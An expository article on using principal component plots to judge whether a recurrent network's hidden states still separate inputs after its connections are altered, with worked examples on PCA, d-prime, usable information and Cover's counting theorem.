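# What principal component plots show about separability when a neural network's connections are altered

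## Hidden activity, altered connections and the principal component plot

A principal component plot shows data with many dimensions in only two or three. Researchers use these plots to see how an artificial neural network's internal activity changes as it processes an input, and whether different inputs send that activity along different paths. Often they also alter the network's connections, for example by adding noise to them or deleting some, and plot the paths again. If paths that were separate before the change overlap after it, the network may still distinguish the inputs, because the paths may differ in dimensions the plot leaves out.

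Principal component analysis (PCA), the method used to make the plot, is a general statistical tool that isn't specific to neural networks. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as a way of making large datasets easier to interpret while losing as little information as possible, by constructing new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. "Information" here means variance, the spread of the data, and a plot can keep most of the variance while losing the differences that distinguish two inputs.

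### Hidden states and trajectories

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the activity that reaches it, multiplied by the weight of each connection, and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its own activity. The units between the input and the output form the hidden layer. In a recurrent network the hidden units also feed back onto one another, so that their activity at one time step depends on their activity at the step before:

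h(t) = f( W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b )

Here x(t) is the input at time t, U holds the input weights, W holds the recurrent weights, b is a list of constants, and f is the fixed function. A common choice for f leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Another set of weights, the readout, turns h(t) into the network's output.

The hidden state h(t) of a network with 150 hidden units is a list of 150 numbers, and it helps to treat that list as a single point in a space with 150 axes. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, describe the same convention for recordings from brains, with one axis per neuron. They point out that you can't learn anything about the activity from the size of the whole space, because the space contains every state the neurons could be in. The interesting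 structure is in the much smaller part of the space that the activity visits.

As the network processes an input, the point moves along a path called a trajectory, which can have a definite shape. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), researchers trained recurrent networks to reproduce the output statistics of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that emit symbols while stepping between unobserved states. With no input, trajectories from random starting points all converged to a single fixed point. With random noise as input, they settled into stable orbits whose radius grew in proportion to the variance of the noise. The researchers plotted these results on two or three principal components of the hidden state.

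### Ways of altering the connections

A connectivity perturbation is any change to the weights, most often to the recurrent weights W. People make such changes to imitate faulty hardware or damaged tissue, to shrink a network, or to find out which connections a computation depends on.

Weight noise adds a random amount to each weight. In *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026), researchers used it to imitate the imperfections of neuromorphic chips, which are built on the model of nerve cells. They tested image classifiers under two strengths of weight noise, and separately under noise in the units' membrane potentials, which did more damage. (Noise in the membrane potentials disturbs the state directly and leaves the weights alone, so it is not a connectivity perturbation, though the two can look alike in a plot.)

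Pruning sets chosen weights to zero, usually those that seem to matter least. The idea dates back to at least 1989, when Mozer and Smolensky described a trimming technique called "skeletonization". Jeffrey Elman's *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), an early landmark for component plots, lists it among the tools for understanding what a network has learned.

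Lesioning a unit means holding its activity at zero, which has the same effect on the rest of the network as cutting every connection that leaves the unit. In *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, Wierda, Dora and colleagues (2025) lesioned groups of units in this way. Accuracy fell when they silenced units that responded to a mixture of task features, but it rose when they silenced units that had been nearly inactive during the stimulus. They attribute the rise to removing noise that those units' weak activity had added.

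Many models copy a rule from biology by which each unit either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. This lets a researcher change the strength of excitation relative to inhibition. *Computational mechanisms for temporal integration in the anterior claustrum* is a study of a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex. The researchers isolated one cluster of units from a trained network and cut all its inhibitory weights by 60%. A one-second input then set off more than ten seconds of continuing activity, as it had in slices of real tissue. Cutting the excitatory weights of only a tenth of the units by 60% largely abolished the effect.

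Rank reduction keeps only the strongest modes of a weight matrix. Modes are simple matrices that add up to the full matrix, and each one reads activity along one direction and writes it out along another. Singular value decomposition finds the modes and orders them by strength, and keeping the first k gives a matrix of rank k. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, reduced the rank of the recurrent weights in networks that had learned to stop at a rewarded place on a virtual track by keeping count of their own movement. With five modes, the networks earned over 75% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but they needed at least 224 to earn more than 99%. In a separate test, multiplying every recurrent weight by 1.1 cut the share of rewards to 12.8%. Activity passes through these weights again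 at every time step, so a uniform change of ten percent can compound into a large one.

### From hidden states to a plot

To apply PCA, a researcher first runs a network, altered or not, on many trials and saves the hidden state at every time step.

1. Stack the states. Each row of a large table X holds one hidden state, from one time step of one trial, and each column holds one unit. A thousand trials of 50 steps, in a network of 150 units, give 50,000 rows and 150 columns. Nothing in the table marks which input produced which row.

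2. Centre the columns. The researcher subtracts each unit's average activity from its column, so that the cloud of points has its middle at the origin. Some also divide each column by its standard deviation, as the claustrum researchers did, which gives quiet units the same weight as busy ones.

3. Form the covariance matrix. With M rows this is C = XᵀX / (M − 1), a square table with one row and one column per unit. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries record how far pairs of units rise and fall together.

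4. Find the eigenvectors. These are the directions v for which C v = λ v, and the number λ, the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along v. Sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, the eigenvectors are the principal components. The first is the direction along which the cloud is most spread out, the second is the most spread-out direction at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as units.

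5. Project. The position of a hidden state on component k is the sum of its centred activity values, each multiplied by the matching entry of the k-th eigenvector. Plotting the first two or three of these positions and joining the points in order of time gives the familiar picture of trajectories.

Suppose two units each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so that they mostly rise and fall together. The first principal component is the direction in which both change equally, with variance 9. The second is the direction in which one rises as the other falls, with variance 1. A plot of the first component alone shows the units' common level but not the difference between them.

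PCA loses information only in the last step, when the researcher keeps just a few components, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out any variation along the others. The full set of components is just a rotation of the original axes, which preserves every distance between points. Hawes and Nolan used this property to hold chosen components at fixed values, convert the result back into activity for every unit, and observe the effect on behaviour.

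A plot that compares a network before and after a perturbation also requires choosing whether to fit the axes to the states from before, the states from after, or both together.

### Variance share and the participation ratio

The usual measure of how much a plot retains is the variance share of the plotted components, which is the sum of their eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The brain-imaging paper *A Multivariate Granger Causality Concept towards Full Brain Functional Connectivity* gives this formula and the standard reason for discarding the other components: the last ones often account for very little of the variance. Neuroscientists also count the components needed to reach a fixed share. According to Jazayeri and Ostojic, that share differs from study to study, and 80% is a common choice.

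The participation ratio avoids the need for a cut-off. It is the square of the summed eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

A network with three hidden units might have component variances of 6, 3 and 1. The total is 10, so the components account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the variance, and a plot of the first two covers 90% of the variance. The participation ratio is 10² / (36 + 9 + 1) = 100 / 46, or about 2.2. It would be exactly 3 if the variances were equal, and about 1.5 if they were 8, 1 and 1, although the activity would still extend in three directions.

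*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls the participation ratio a soft count of dimensions. When D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank, which is the strict count, to D + 1 but barely changes the participation ratio. This makes the ratio convenient for describing noisy data, but it also means that a direction with little variance barely affects the ratio, regardless of what information it carries.

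The ratio is also biased downward in small samples. Chun and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the reciprocal of the measured ratio is roughly 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of recorded neurons and γ the true value. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons drawn from a much larger population, a true value of 50 is measured as about 25, and a true value of 25 as about 17. A perturbation that halved the true dimensionality would therefore appear to reduce it by only about a third. In an artificial network the researcher can record every unit, which leaves only the bias from sampling inputs, and Chun and colleagues provide a correction for that case.

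### Elman's sentences

Elman wanted to know whether a network could represent sentence structure without built-in grammar. His network had 70 hidden units and read sentences one word at a time, predicting the next word at each step. A set of "context" units fed the previous hidden state back into the hidden layer. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with 23 vocabulary items. Verbs had to agree in number with their subjects, some verbs required an object while others could not take one, and relative clauses could nest inside one another. Each item had its own arbitrary code, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or as plural.

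The network failed to learn when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start, so Elman trained it in four phases of 10,000 sentences each, the first with only simple sentences and the last with 75% complex ones. Afterwards, its predictions on new sentences were close to the true probabilities of the next word (the average cosine was 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match in direction).

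To find out how it did this, he froze the weights, passed the training set through the network, saved the hidden states and computed their principal components. Then he traced individual sentences along different components to find which components showed a given grammatical distinction.

Component 2 reflected whether the main subject was singular or plural. The trajectories for "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" differed slightly on that component after the first word but no longer differed after the main verb. When the same relative clause came between subject and verb, as in "boys who boys chase chase boy" and its singular counterpart, the trajectories stayed apart throughout the clause and converged at the main verb. Elman argued that they converged because nothing after the main verb depends on the subject's number. One of the earliest plots of this kind therefore showed converging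 trajectories in a network that was working well.

Verbs that require, permit or forbid an object occupied different places in the plane of components 1 and 3. Component 4 separated nouns from verbs. Clause embedding appeared in the plane of components 1 and 11. There, a relative clause traced roughly the same shape as the main clause but shifted to one side, and a clause inside that relative clause traced it again, shifted further. A plot of only the first three components would have shown neither the noun-verb distinction nor component 11's part in the embedding.

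Elman cautioned that PCA is linear, whereas the next layer of a network may combine the components nonlinearly, so the components may give an incomplete picture of the computation. Jazayeri and Ostojic illustrate a related limit with a ring. A single number, the angle, specifies a point's position on the ring, but a flat ring takes up two linear dimensions and a warped one three or more. Because PCA measures linear dimensions, it can make a simple variable look complicated.

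He also cautioned that shifting a copy of the same figure to mark each level of embedding works only as long as the states are precise enough to keep the copies apart, which depends on the number of hidden units and on numerical precision. In his simulation, the representation itself degraded after about three levels, even though the connections had not changed. Predictions suffered more for clauses embedded in the middle of a sentence, where the network must return to an earlier subject to get the verb right, than for clauses added at the end.

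Like him, some modern researchers have looked beyond the leading components. In *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (2026), researchers trained small classifiers to name the class of an image from three neighbouring components at a time. The classes looked cleanly separated in the plots of components 4 to 6, and classifiers using those components were also highly accurate. Beyond component 20 accuracy fell to chance, so in that network the later components could be discarded, at least for classifiers that saw three at a time.

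### Current practice

In a 2025 study, Wierda and colleagues trained 200 recurrent networks, each with 150 units, on a task first designed for rats. Each network receives a signal representing the rate of light flashes, sound clicks or both, and must indicate whether the rate is above or below 12.5 per second. The researchers stacked the hidden states from all correct trials, as in the steps above, kept three components, and averaged the trajectories within each condition, such as high-rate sound or low-rate light. They did this to "qualitatively assess" how the activity encodes the task and how separable the conditions are.

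The three example networks looked different. In one, the paths split mainly by whether the rate was high or low. In another, they split mainly by sense, sight against sound, and less by rate. Wierda and colleagues took this as a sign that each network solves the task with its own dynamics, and the plots work well as a first look at 200 networks. The analysis included only trials with correct output, so on every plotted trial the difference between high and low had reached the readout, and it could only have come from the hidden state. The smaller split by rate in the second network is therefore not evidence that it represented the rate less well. Averaging also removes the scatter of individual trials, so the plot does not show whether a gap between two average paths is large or small compared with that scatter.

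In *Sequential temporal anticipation characterized by neural power modulation*, Teng, Zhang and Ding (2025) studied timing by having people listen for a faint tone that could occur at one of three moments in two seconds of noise. They trained networks of 100 units on the same task, then shifted the balance of excitation and inhibition in one trained network from −40% to +40% in steps of five percentage points. At −5%, for example, they reduced excitatory weights by 5% and increased inhibitory weights by 5%. They changed the two in opposite directions because strengthening excitation alone might have driven the network into chaos or silence.

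Most of the altered networks stopped working. Teng and colleagues scored them by d-prime, which here compares how often the network reported a tone that was present with how often it reported one that was absent. Only five of the sixteen altered settings (−10, −5, 5, 10 and 15 percent) gave meaningful positive values, and the team analysed hidden activity only in those five. At −5 percent the network still performed within the human range, and its activity peaked progressively earlier from the first expected moment to the third, much as activity in the listeners' brain recordings had.

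They averaged the activity of all the units into a single curve instead of drawing a component plot. This amounts to projecting the hidden state onto one direction, with equal weight on every unit. Averaging makes sense for comparison with scalp electrodes, which also pick up summed activity, but it compresses the hidden state more than three components do. The poor output scores in the eleven failed settings don't show whether the hidden states still differed between trials with and without a tone, because the readout was trained on the original network's activity and may no longer have suited the altered network.

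Wierda and colleagues plotted components of intact networks, and Teng and colleagues altered connections without plotting components. A researcher who does both will eventually find that the trajectories for two inputs are well apart in the plot of the original network but overlap in the plot of the altered one. The overlap could mean that the altered network's activity no longer differs between the inputs, or that it still differs along components the plot left out.

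## What it means for inputs to be separable

Researchers use "separable" to mean at least five different things about two inputs: that their hidden states are distinct points, that those states carry information about the input, that a boundary of some shape can separate them, that a flat boundary can separate them, or that the network's own readout responds to the difference. Changing the network's connections can remove one of these properties and leave another, so anyone claiming that two inputs have become inseparable needs to specify which one was lost.

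### Distinct states and information

Two hidden states are distinct if at least one unit's activity differs between them. In a noiseless network with exact arithmetic, each input produces a single state at a given time step, so an ideal observer could tell two inputs apart whenever their states are distinct. If every unit's activity includes continuous random noise, no two trials produce exactly the same state, so distinctness is almost no evidence that the inputs are separable. A network whose input weights were all zero would still produce a hundred different states in a hundred trials, and nobody could work out from them which input was present.

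Mutual information rules out that case. Let s be the input, which the researcher picks at random on each trial, and h the hidden state. Then

I(s; h) = H(s) − H(s | h)

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the input before anyone looks at the state, measured in bits, and H(s | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For two equally likely inputs H(s) is one bit. The mutual information is zero exactly when both inputs produce the same distribution of states.

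States can carry information about the input even when no rule sorts every trial correctly. Suppose one unit's activity follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for the first input and on 1 for the second. The curves overlap so heavily that the best possible rule, guessing the second input whenever the activity exceeds 0.5, is right on only 69% of trials. The activity carries about 0.16 bits about the input, while the guess carries only about 0.11 bits because it discards how far the activity was from 0.5.

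That drop is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which holds for any function g:

I(s; g(h)) ≤ I(s; h)

Computing something from the hidden state cannot add information about the input. Projecting the hidden state onto two principal components is one such computation, so if the points for two inputs fall in different parts of the plot, beyond what noise would produce, the full hidden states must differ too. An output that distinguishes the inputs also proves that the hidden states differ. If the points overlap in the plot, the full hidden states may still differ. For the same reason that a projection cannot add information, once no further relevant input arrives, the information in the hidden state can only stay the same or decrease from one time step to the next.

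Mutual information does not measure how large a difference is. If a perturbation shrank every hidden state to a millionth of its size, a noiseless network with exact arithmetic would lose no information. Such shrinkage loses information only when there is noise or rounding.

### Curved and flat boundaries

Two groups of hidden states are linearly separable if a flat boundary can sort them without error. This means there are weights w and a threshold t such that w·h > t for every state h in one group and w·h < t for every state h in the other. The boundary is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Nonlinear separability replaces w·h with a nonlinear function of h. The researcher then has to specify which functions are allowed, or require the rule to work on new trials, because a complicated enough boundary can separate any finite set of distinct points.

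The exclusive-or problem shows how the two differ. In this example, two hidden units produce four tight clusters of states, centred on (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1). A state belongs to class P if the product of its two activities is positive and to class N if it is negative, so each class occupies two opposite corners of a square.

No line separates the P corners from the N corners. Putting both P corners above the threshold requires w₁ + w₂ > t and −w₁ − w₂ > t, and adding these gives t < 0. Putting both N corners below it requires w₁ − w₂ < t and −w₁ + w₂ < t, which gives t > 0, a contradiction. A simple nonlinear rule, the sign of the product of the two activities, classifies every state correctly unless noise moves it across one of the axes.

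The two classes also have the same average state, (0, 0). *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing a chosen concept from a network's hidden states, proves that linear predictors do no better than a constant guess, under every convex penalty for errors, if and only if all the classes have the same mean. A penalty is convex, as the one used in logistic regression is, if the average penalty for two predictions is always at least the penalty for their average. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, so if the means are equal, the average predictions are too. By convexity, the average penalty for each class is at least the penalty for that shared average prediction, so guessing it every time would do at least as well.

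The result does not apply to the number of errors, because that isn't a convex penalty. A line that separates the corner (+1, +1) from the other three puts three of the four clusters on the correct side, so it classifies 75% of trials correctly when the clusters are equally common. Logistic regression fitted to the same states would give each class a probability of 50% on every trial. Two researchers could therefore both use a linear classifier on this activity and report different accuracies, one 75% and the other chance.

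Exclusive-or can also make classes hard to tell apart in a plot. If a researcher averages the trajectories within each class before plotting, as Wierda and colleagues did with their task conditions, the two averages coincide on every component, so keeping all the components would not separate them. Plotting single trials helps only if the plot keeps a suitable direction. Projected onto either unit's axis, both classes have half their states at +1 and half at −1, so the class cannot be identified. Projected onto the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (+1, +1), class P falls at the two ends and class N in the middle, so the distance from the centre identifies the class.

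The two classes become linearly separable if a third unit carries the product of the first two. Class P then sits at height +1 and class N at height −1, and a horizontal plane separates them. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, used this method to extend results about flat boundaries to spheres and polynomial surfaces, which become flat when the right functions of the original coordinates are added as new coordinates.

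### D-prime

Noise usually makes perfect sorting impossible, and researchers then want a measure of degree. For flat boundaries the standard one is d-prime. Let δ be the difference between the mean hidden states of two classes, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the states within a class, assumed to be the same for both. Then

d′² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

With a single unit, this measure reduces to the distance between the means divided by the standard deviation. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, identify the general form as the Mahalanobis distance between the means, which scales each direction by the noise along it.

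The formula comes from looking for the best direction along which to read the states. That direction is w = Σ⁻¹δ. Along it the class means lie δᵀΣ⁻¹δ apart, which is d′², and the noise variance wᵀΣw is also d′², so the standard deviation is d′. The means are therefore d′ standard deviations apart. For two equally likely Gaussian classes the best threshold is halfway between them, d′/2 standard deviations from each, and the rule is right with probability

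accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. A d-prime of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 69%, 2 gives 84%, 3 gives 93% and 4 gives 98%.

The inverse matrix matters because noise in different units is often correlated. For example, suppose that within each class two units have variance 5 and covariance 4, and that each unit's mean activity differs by 2 between the classes. Either unit alone has a d-prime of 0.89 and gives 67% accuracy. If both means change in the same direction, using the two units together raises d-prime only to 0.94 and accuracy to 68%, because the noise also tends to move both units up or down together. If one mean rises while the other falls, d-prime is 2.83 and accuracy is 92%. The distance between the class means is the same in both cases, so measuring the distance between two average trajectories would not reveal this difference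 in separability.

Neuroscientists apply the same formula to recordings. *Task-specific invariant representation in auditory cortex* used it to measure how well the activity of simultaneously recorded neurons distinguished target sounds from other sounds. Teng and colleagues computed their d-prime from the network's reports of a tone. A network can score high on the hidden-state version and near zero on the behavioural one if the readout is insensitive to the difference between the hidden states.

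D-prime survives any invertible linear change of coordinates. Replace every hidden state h by Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant shift. The mean difference becomes Aδ and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so

(Aδ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Aδ) = δᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹ A δ = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Rotating the axes, stretching them or mixing the units reversibly does not change d-prime. Herrera-Esposito and Burge (2025), in *Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis*, note that these operations can change another measure of the distance between classes, the Wasserstein distance, which measures the effort of moving one cloud of points onto another.

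Rescaling a unit's activity also changes its share of the variance, sometimes drastically, but leaves d-prime the same. Suppose one unit has variance 98 and its activity doesn't depend on the input. A second unit, uncorrelated with the first, has noise variance 1 and a mean that differs by 2 between two equally common inputs. The difference in means adds 1 to its variance, so the second unit accounts for 2% of the total variance, and its d-prime is 2. If its activity is multiplied by ten, its variance rises to 200 and its share to 67%, and the first principal component now lies along its axis. The difference in means grows to 20 and the noise standard deviation to 10, so d-prime is still 2.

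In some networks, a researcher can make this change without affecting behaviour. This works if each unit simply passes on the sum of its inputs, or zero when the sum is negative. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten (leaving any connection from the unit to itself as it was) then changes the hidden states and their component plot, but none of the network's outputs.

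A matrix that isn't invertible, such as a projection onto two components, can only lower d-prime or leave it unchanged, because the best direction within the plane was already available in the full space.

D-prime measures how well a flat boundary separates two classes, and it gives the best possible accuracy only when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. When the covariances differ, researchers often substitute the average of the two matrices. Das and Geisler show that in one dimension this can understate the true discriminability by nearly 30%, even when the means are far apart. It does worst when the means are equal, because d-prime is then zero even though a wide distribution and a narrow one around the same centre are still partly distinguishable. Das and Geisler therefore define a broader index, which is the d-prime that two Gaussian classes with equal covariance would need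 to match the best accuracy any rule could achieve on the actual classes. As the clusters in the exclusive-or example tighten, this index grows without limit, while ordinary d-prime stays at zero.

### What a limited reader can use

These cases all depend on the reader, meaning any rule that takes a hidden state and returns an answer about the input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the reader. They use the example of an encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so it carries full information about its contents in Shannon's sense, but it is almost useless to anyone who can't break the cipher.

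Their definition starts with a family V of allowed prediction rules. Each rule f takes a state h and returns a probability for every possible input, and the family must include rules that ignore the state. The remaining uncertainty for such a reader is the smallest average surprise that any rule in the family achieves:

H_V(s | h) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[h](s)

Here f[h](s) is the probability that the rule gave to the input that was really present. Usable information is the improvement over guessing without the state:

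I_V(h → s) = H_V(s | nothing) − H_V(s | h)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals mutual information. If V contains only linear rules with Gaussian errors and the target is a number, it equals the proportion of variance explained, up to a scaling factor. In the exclusive-or example, a linear family extracts 0 bits from the states, because its best rule assigns each answer a probability of one half for every input. A family that includes the product of the two activities extracts the full bit.

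Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Decrypting the message increases it, and so does adding a unit that computes the product in the exclusive-or network, which takes a linear reader from 0 bits to 1. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the new feature only makes existing information easier to use. Altering connections can also reduce usable information. A perturbation could rearrange four well-sorted clusters into an exclusive-or pattern, which would leave a linear reader with 0 bits while the mutual information stayed the same.

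There is a practical reason to prefer the restricted measure as well. Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for states with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from a finite sample with a known margin of error, as long as the family V isn't too rich. A decoder's score is an estimate of this kind, which is why the type of decoder belongs in any statement of the result. (How to train and validate one is a separate matter.)

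### The network's own readout

Separability is most restricted at the readout, because the readout's weights are fixed. For a linear readout, the output is y = Rh + c, where R holds the readout weights and h is the hidden state. Two hidden states h₁ and h₂ produce different outputs at that moment only if R(h₁ − h₂) is not zero. If the network selects a response by comparing its outputs, the difference must also be large enough to change which response it selects.

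A readout can miss a difference that a linear decoder fitted to the network's states could find. Suppose the readout adds up the activity of two units, and one input produces the state (1, −1) while the other produces (−1, 1). The output is 0 for both inputs, even though d-prime can be arbitrarily high if the noise is low enough. Larger networks can have many more dimensions in which the readout misses differences. With 150 hidden units and two outputs, at least 148 dimensions of the hidden space have no immediate effect on the output.

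In a recurrent network, a difference that the readout ignores now may pass through the recurrent weights into a direction that affects the output several steps later. A memory held during a delay would have to do this. Determining whether a network uses a difference therefore requires examining the rest of the trial. *LEACE* notes that what it means for a model to "use" a concept is often vague, and adopts only a necessary condition, that the outputs must carry significant mutual information about the concept.

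A perturbation can also make the existing readout fail while the inputs remain linearly separable. If altered recurrent weights rotate the difference between two inputs into a new direction, a newly trained linear decoder will still distinguish the inputs, but the old readout still projects the state onto the old direction and can miss the difference.

### Counting the groupings

With more than two inputs, separability also depends on how the task groups them. A network that receives eight inputs might have to respond one way to four of them and another way to the rest, and later have to group them differently. Labelling each input plus or minus gives 2⁸ = 256 possible groupings, if swapping the labels counts as a new grouping. One measure of separability is how many of these groupings a flat boundary can produce.

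Thomas Cover's counting theorem, best known from a paper of 1965, gives the answer. For N points in n dimensions, with a boundary that doesn't have to pass through the origin, the number of linearly separable groupings is

2 × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line, and in three dimensions that no four lie on one plane.

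Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Each grouping of the existing points that a flat boundary can produce becomes two groupings if some such boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. Otherwise the new point can fall on only one side, and the grouping does not split. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of groupings that double is the count for the old points in one dimension fewer. Repeating this step produces the sum.

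For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable groupings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two groupings that a line can't separate are the exclusive-or grouping and the same grouping with its labels swapped. For eight points, the count depends on the dimension as follows.

| Dimensions | Groupings a flat boundary can produce | Share of 256 |
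|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6% |
| 2 | 58 | 23% |
| 3 | 128 | 50% |
| 4 | 198 | 77% |
| 5 | 240 | 94% |
| 6 | 254 | 99% |
| 7 | 256 | 100% |

The halfway mark at three dimensions follows from a result of Cover's. A flat boundary in three dimensions has four adjustable numbers, three weights and a threshold, and Cover showed that exactly half of all groupings are possible when there are two points for every adjustable number. He proposed this ratio as the natural capacity of a linear unit.

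Real hidden states often have more structure than general position allows, which lowers the count. If the eight inputs combine three yes-or-no features and the states sit at the corners of a cube, four states lie on each face, which general position rules out. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, prove bounds for such cases that put the cube's count strictly between 58 and 128, and the exact number is 104. All these counts assume points without noise and include groupings with any gap between the groups, however thin. With noise, fewer groupings can be separated reliably.

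Suppose a perturbation squeezes eight states from seven dimensions into a plane, and they land in general position. A line can still separate any of the 28 pairs of states. But a linear readout can now produce at most 58 of the 256 groupings, and the network will fail at any task that depends on one of the at least 198 groupings it cannot produce. A researcher who tested the inputs only in pairs would find nothing wrong. The same limit applies to a two-component plot of an intact network. If the network's eight states span seven dimensions, a flat boundary in the full space can make at least 198 groupings that no straight line in the plot can make.

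## Why the directions of largest variance may not separate the inputs

PCA ranks directions by how much the hidden states vary along them, whatever causes the variation. Some of the variation comes from differences between inputs, and the rest from differences among the states that a single input produces. When the variation within inputs is larger, the leading components tend to capture it, and two inputs can overlap completely in a plot even though the full hidden state separates them almost perfectly.

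### How a class difference enters the variance

Suppose a network receives one input with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. As in the definition of d-prime, let δ be the difference between the two mean hidden states, and let Σ be the covariance within each class. The overall mean lies on the line between the class means, a fraction 1 − p of the way from the first to the second. The class means therefore contribute a variance of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), times the squared distance between them, along the direction of δ. PCA ignores the class labels, so the covariance matrix it works from is the sum of both parts:

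C = Σ + p(1 − p) δδᵀ

For two equally common inputs, p(1 − p) is one quarter.

Chang proved in 1983 that the components with the largest variance need not be the ones that best separate two groups. Ian Jolliffe's textbook *Principal Component Analysis* (2002) sets out the result. Let v be the direction of component k and λ the total variance along it. Chang showed that the separation between the groups along that component depends only on

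θ = (v·δ)² / λ

and increases with it. To see why, note that the class means lie v·δ apart along the component. The total variance λ is the noise variance plus p(1 − p)(v·δ)². Subtracting the second part from λ leaves the noise, and a little algebra then gives the component's squared d-prime as θ / (1 − p(1 − p)θ), which rises whenever θ rises.

PCA sorts the components by λ, which is only the denominator of θ. A component can have a large λ because the noise along it is large, and if the component is perpendicular to δ, its θ is zero however large λ is.

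The θ values are also additive across components, because the components are uncorrelated over the whole data set. If S is the sum of θ over any set of components, the squared d-prime available from that set is S / (1 − p(1 − p)S). A researcher who knows the labels can therefore calculate how much each component contributes to linear separability.

In the d-prime example with two correlated units, suppose the two inputs are equally common. If both units' means shift in the same direction between inputs, the first principal component holds 92% of the variance and the whole class difference. If the means shift in opposite directions, the first component still holds 75% of the variance, but its d-prime is 0 because the whole class difference lies along the second component. A plot of the first component alone would show a slight separation in the network where the best linear reader classifies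 68% of inputs correctly, and none in the network where it classifies 92% correctly.

Jolliffe cites a satellite imaging study in which Townshend (1984) analysed seven spectral bands. The last of the seven principal components accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance but was important for distinguishing types of land cover.

Estimates of small eigenvalues from a finite sample tend to be too low, as Friedman pointed out in 1989. Since θ divides by the eigenvalue, a low-variance component can look more useful than it is. The remedy is to test the component on new data, not to discard it just because its variance is small.

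### A two-axis example

Suppose a hidden state has only two axes, and the network receives two equally common inputs. Axis 1 has a lot of noise and no difference between the inputs, while axis 2 has very little noise and a modest difference between them.

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise standard deviation | 10 | 0.1 |
| Distance between class means | 0 | 1 |
| Noise variance | 100 | 0.01 |
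| Variance from the class difference | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of total variance | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| d-prime | 0 | 10 |

The first principal component is axis 1. A classifier given only this component performs at chance, because both inputs produce the same distribution along it. A classifier given the full state has a d-prime of 10 and makes about one error in 3.5 million trials. The activity also looks one-dimensional by its participation ratio, which is 1.005.

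Reducing the noise on axis 2 would separate the inputs better but slightly lower the axis's share of the variance. If the noise standard deviation fell from 0.1 to 0.01, d-prime would rise to 100.

Readers can miss the difference even when both components are plotted. If the two axes of the plot have the same scale, the points spread over about 60 units horizontally, and the inputs form two thin stripes 1 unit apart. Plotting software that stretches each axis to fit the data would make the stripes obvious. A third axis with a noise standard deviation of 5 and no class difference would replace axis 2 in the plot. The two plotted components would then account for 99.8% of the variance and show no difference between the inputs.

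### When the leading components do separate the inputs

PCA finds the separating direction if the noise is equally strong in every direction. The difference between the two class means adds variance only along δ, the direction from one mean to the other, so the total variance is largest there. The first component therefore lies along δ, however small the difference, as long as there is enough data to measure it.

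When the noise is unequal, the class difference has to add enough variance to exceed that of the noisiest direction. In the two-axis example, the means would have to lie more than 20 apart on axis 2, a d-prime of 200, before that axis became the first component. Jolliffe recommends caution with PCA on pooled groups because it works well only if the variation between groups dominates the variation within them. He also describes creating the favourable case by rescaling the data until the within-group noise is equal in all directions, then finding the components of the group means. This method uses the labels, so it is no longer ordinary PCA.

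Separating more inputs can require more components. The means for eight inputs can span seven dimensions, and if the noise is equal in all directions, the first seven components capture all seven dimensions. A plot of only two components can leave out most of the difference between some pairs of inputs.

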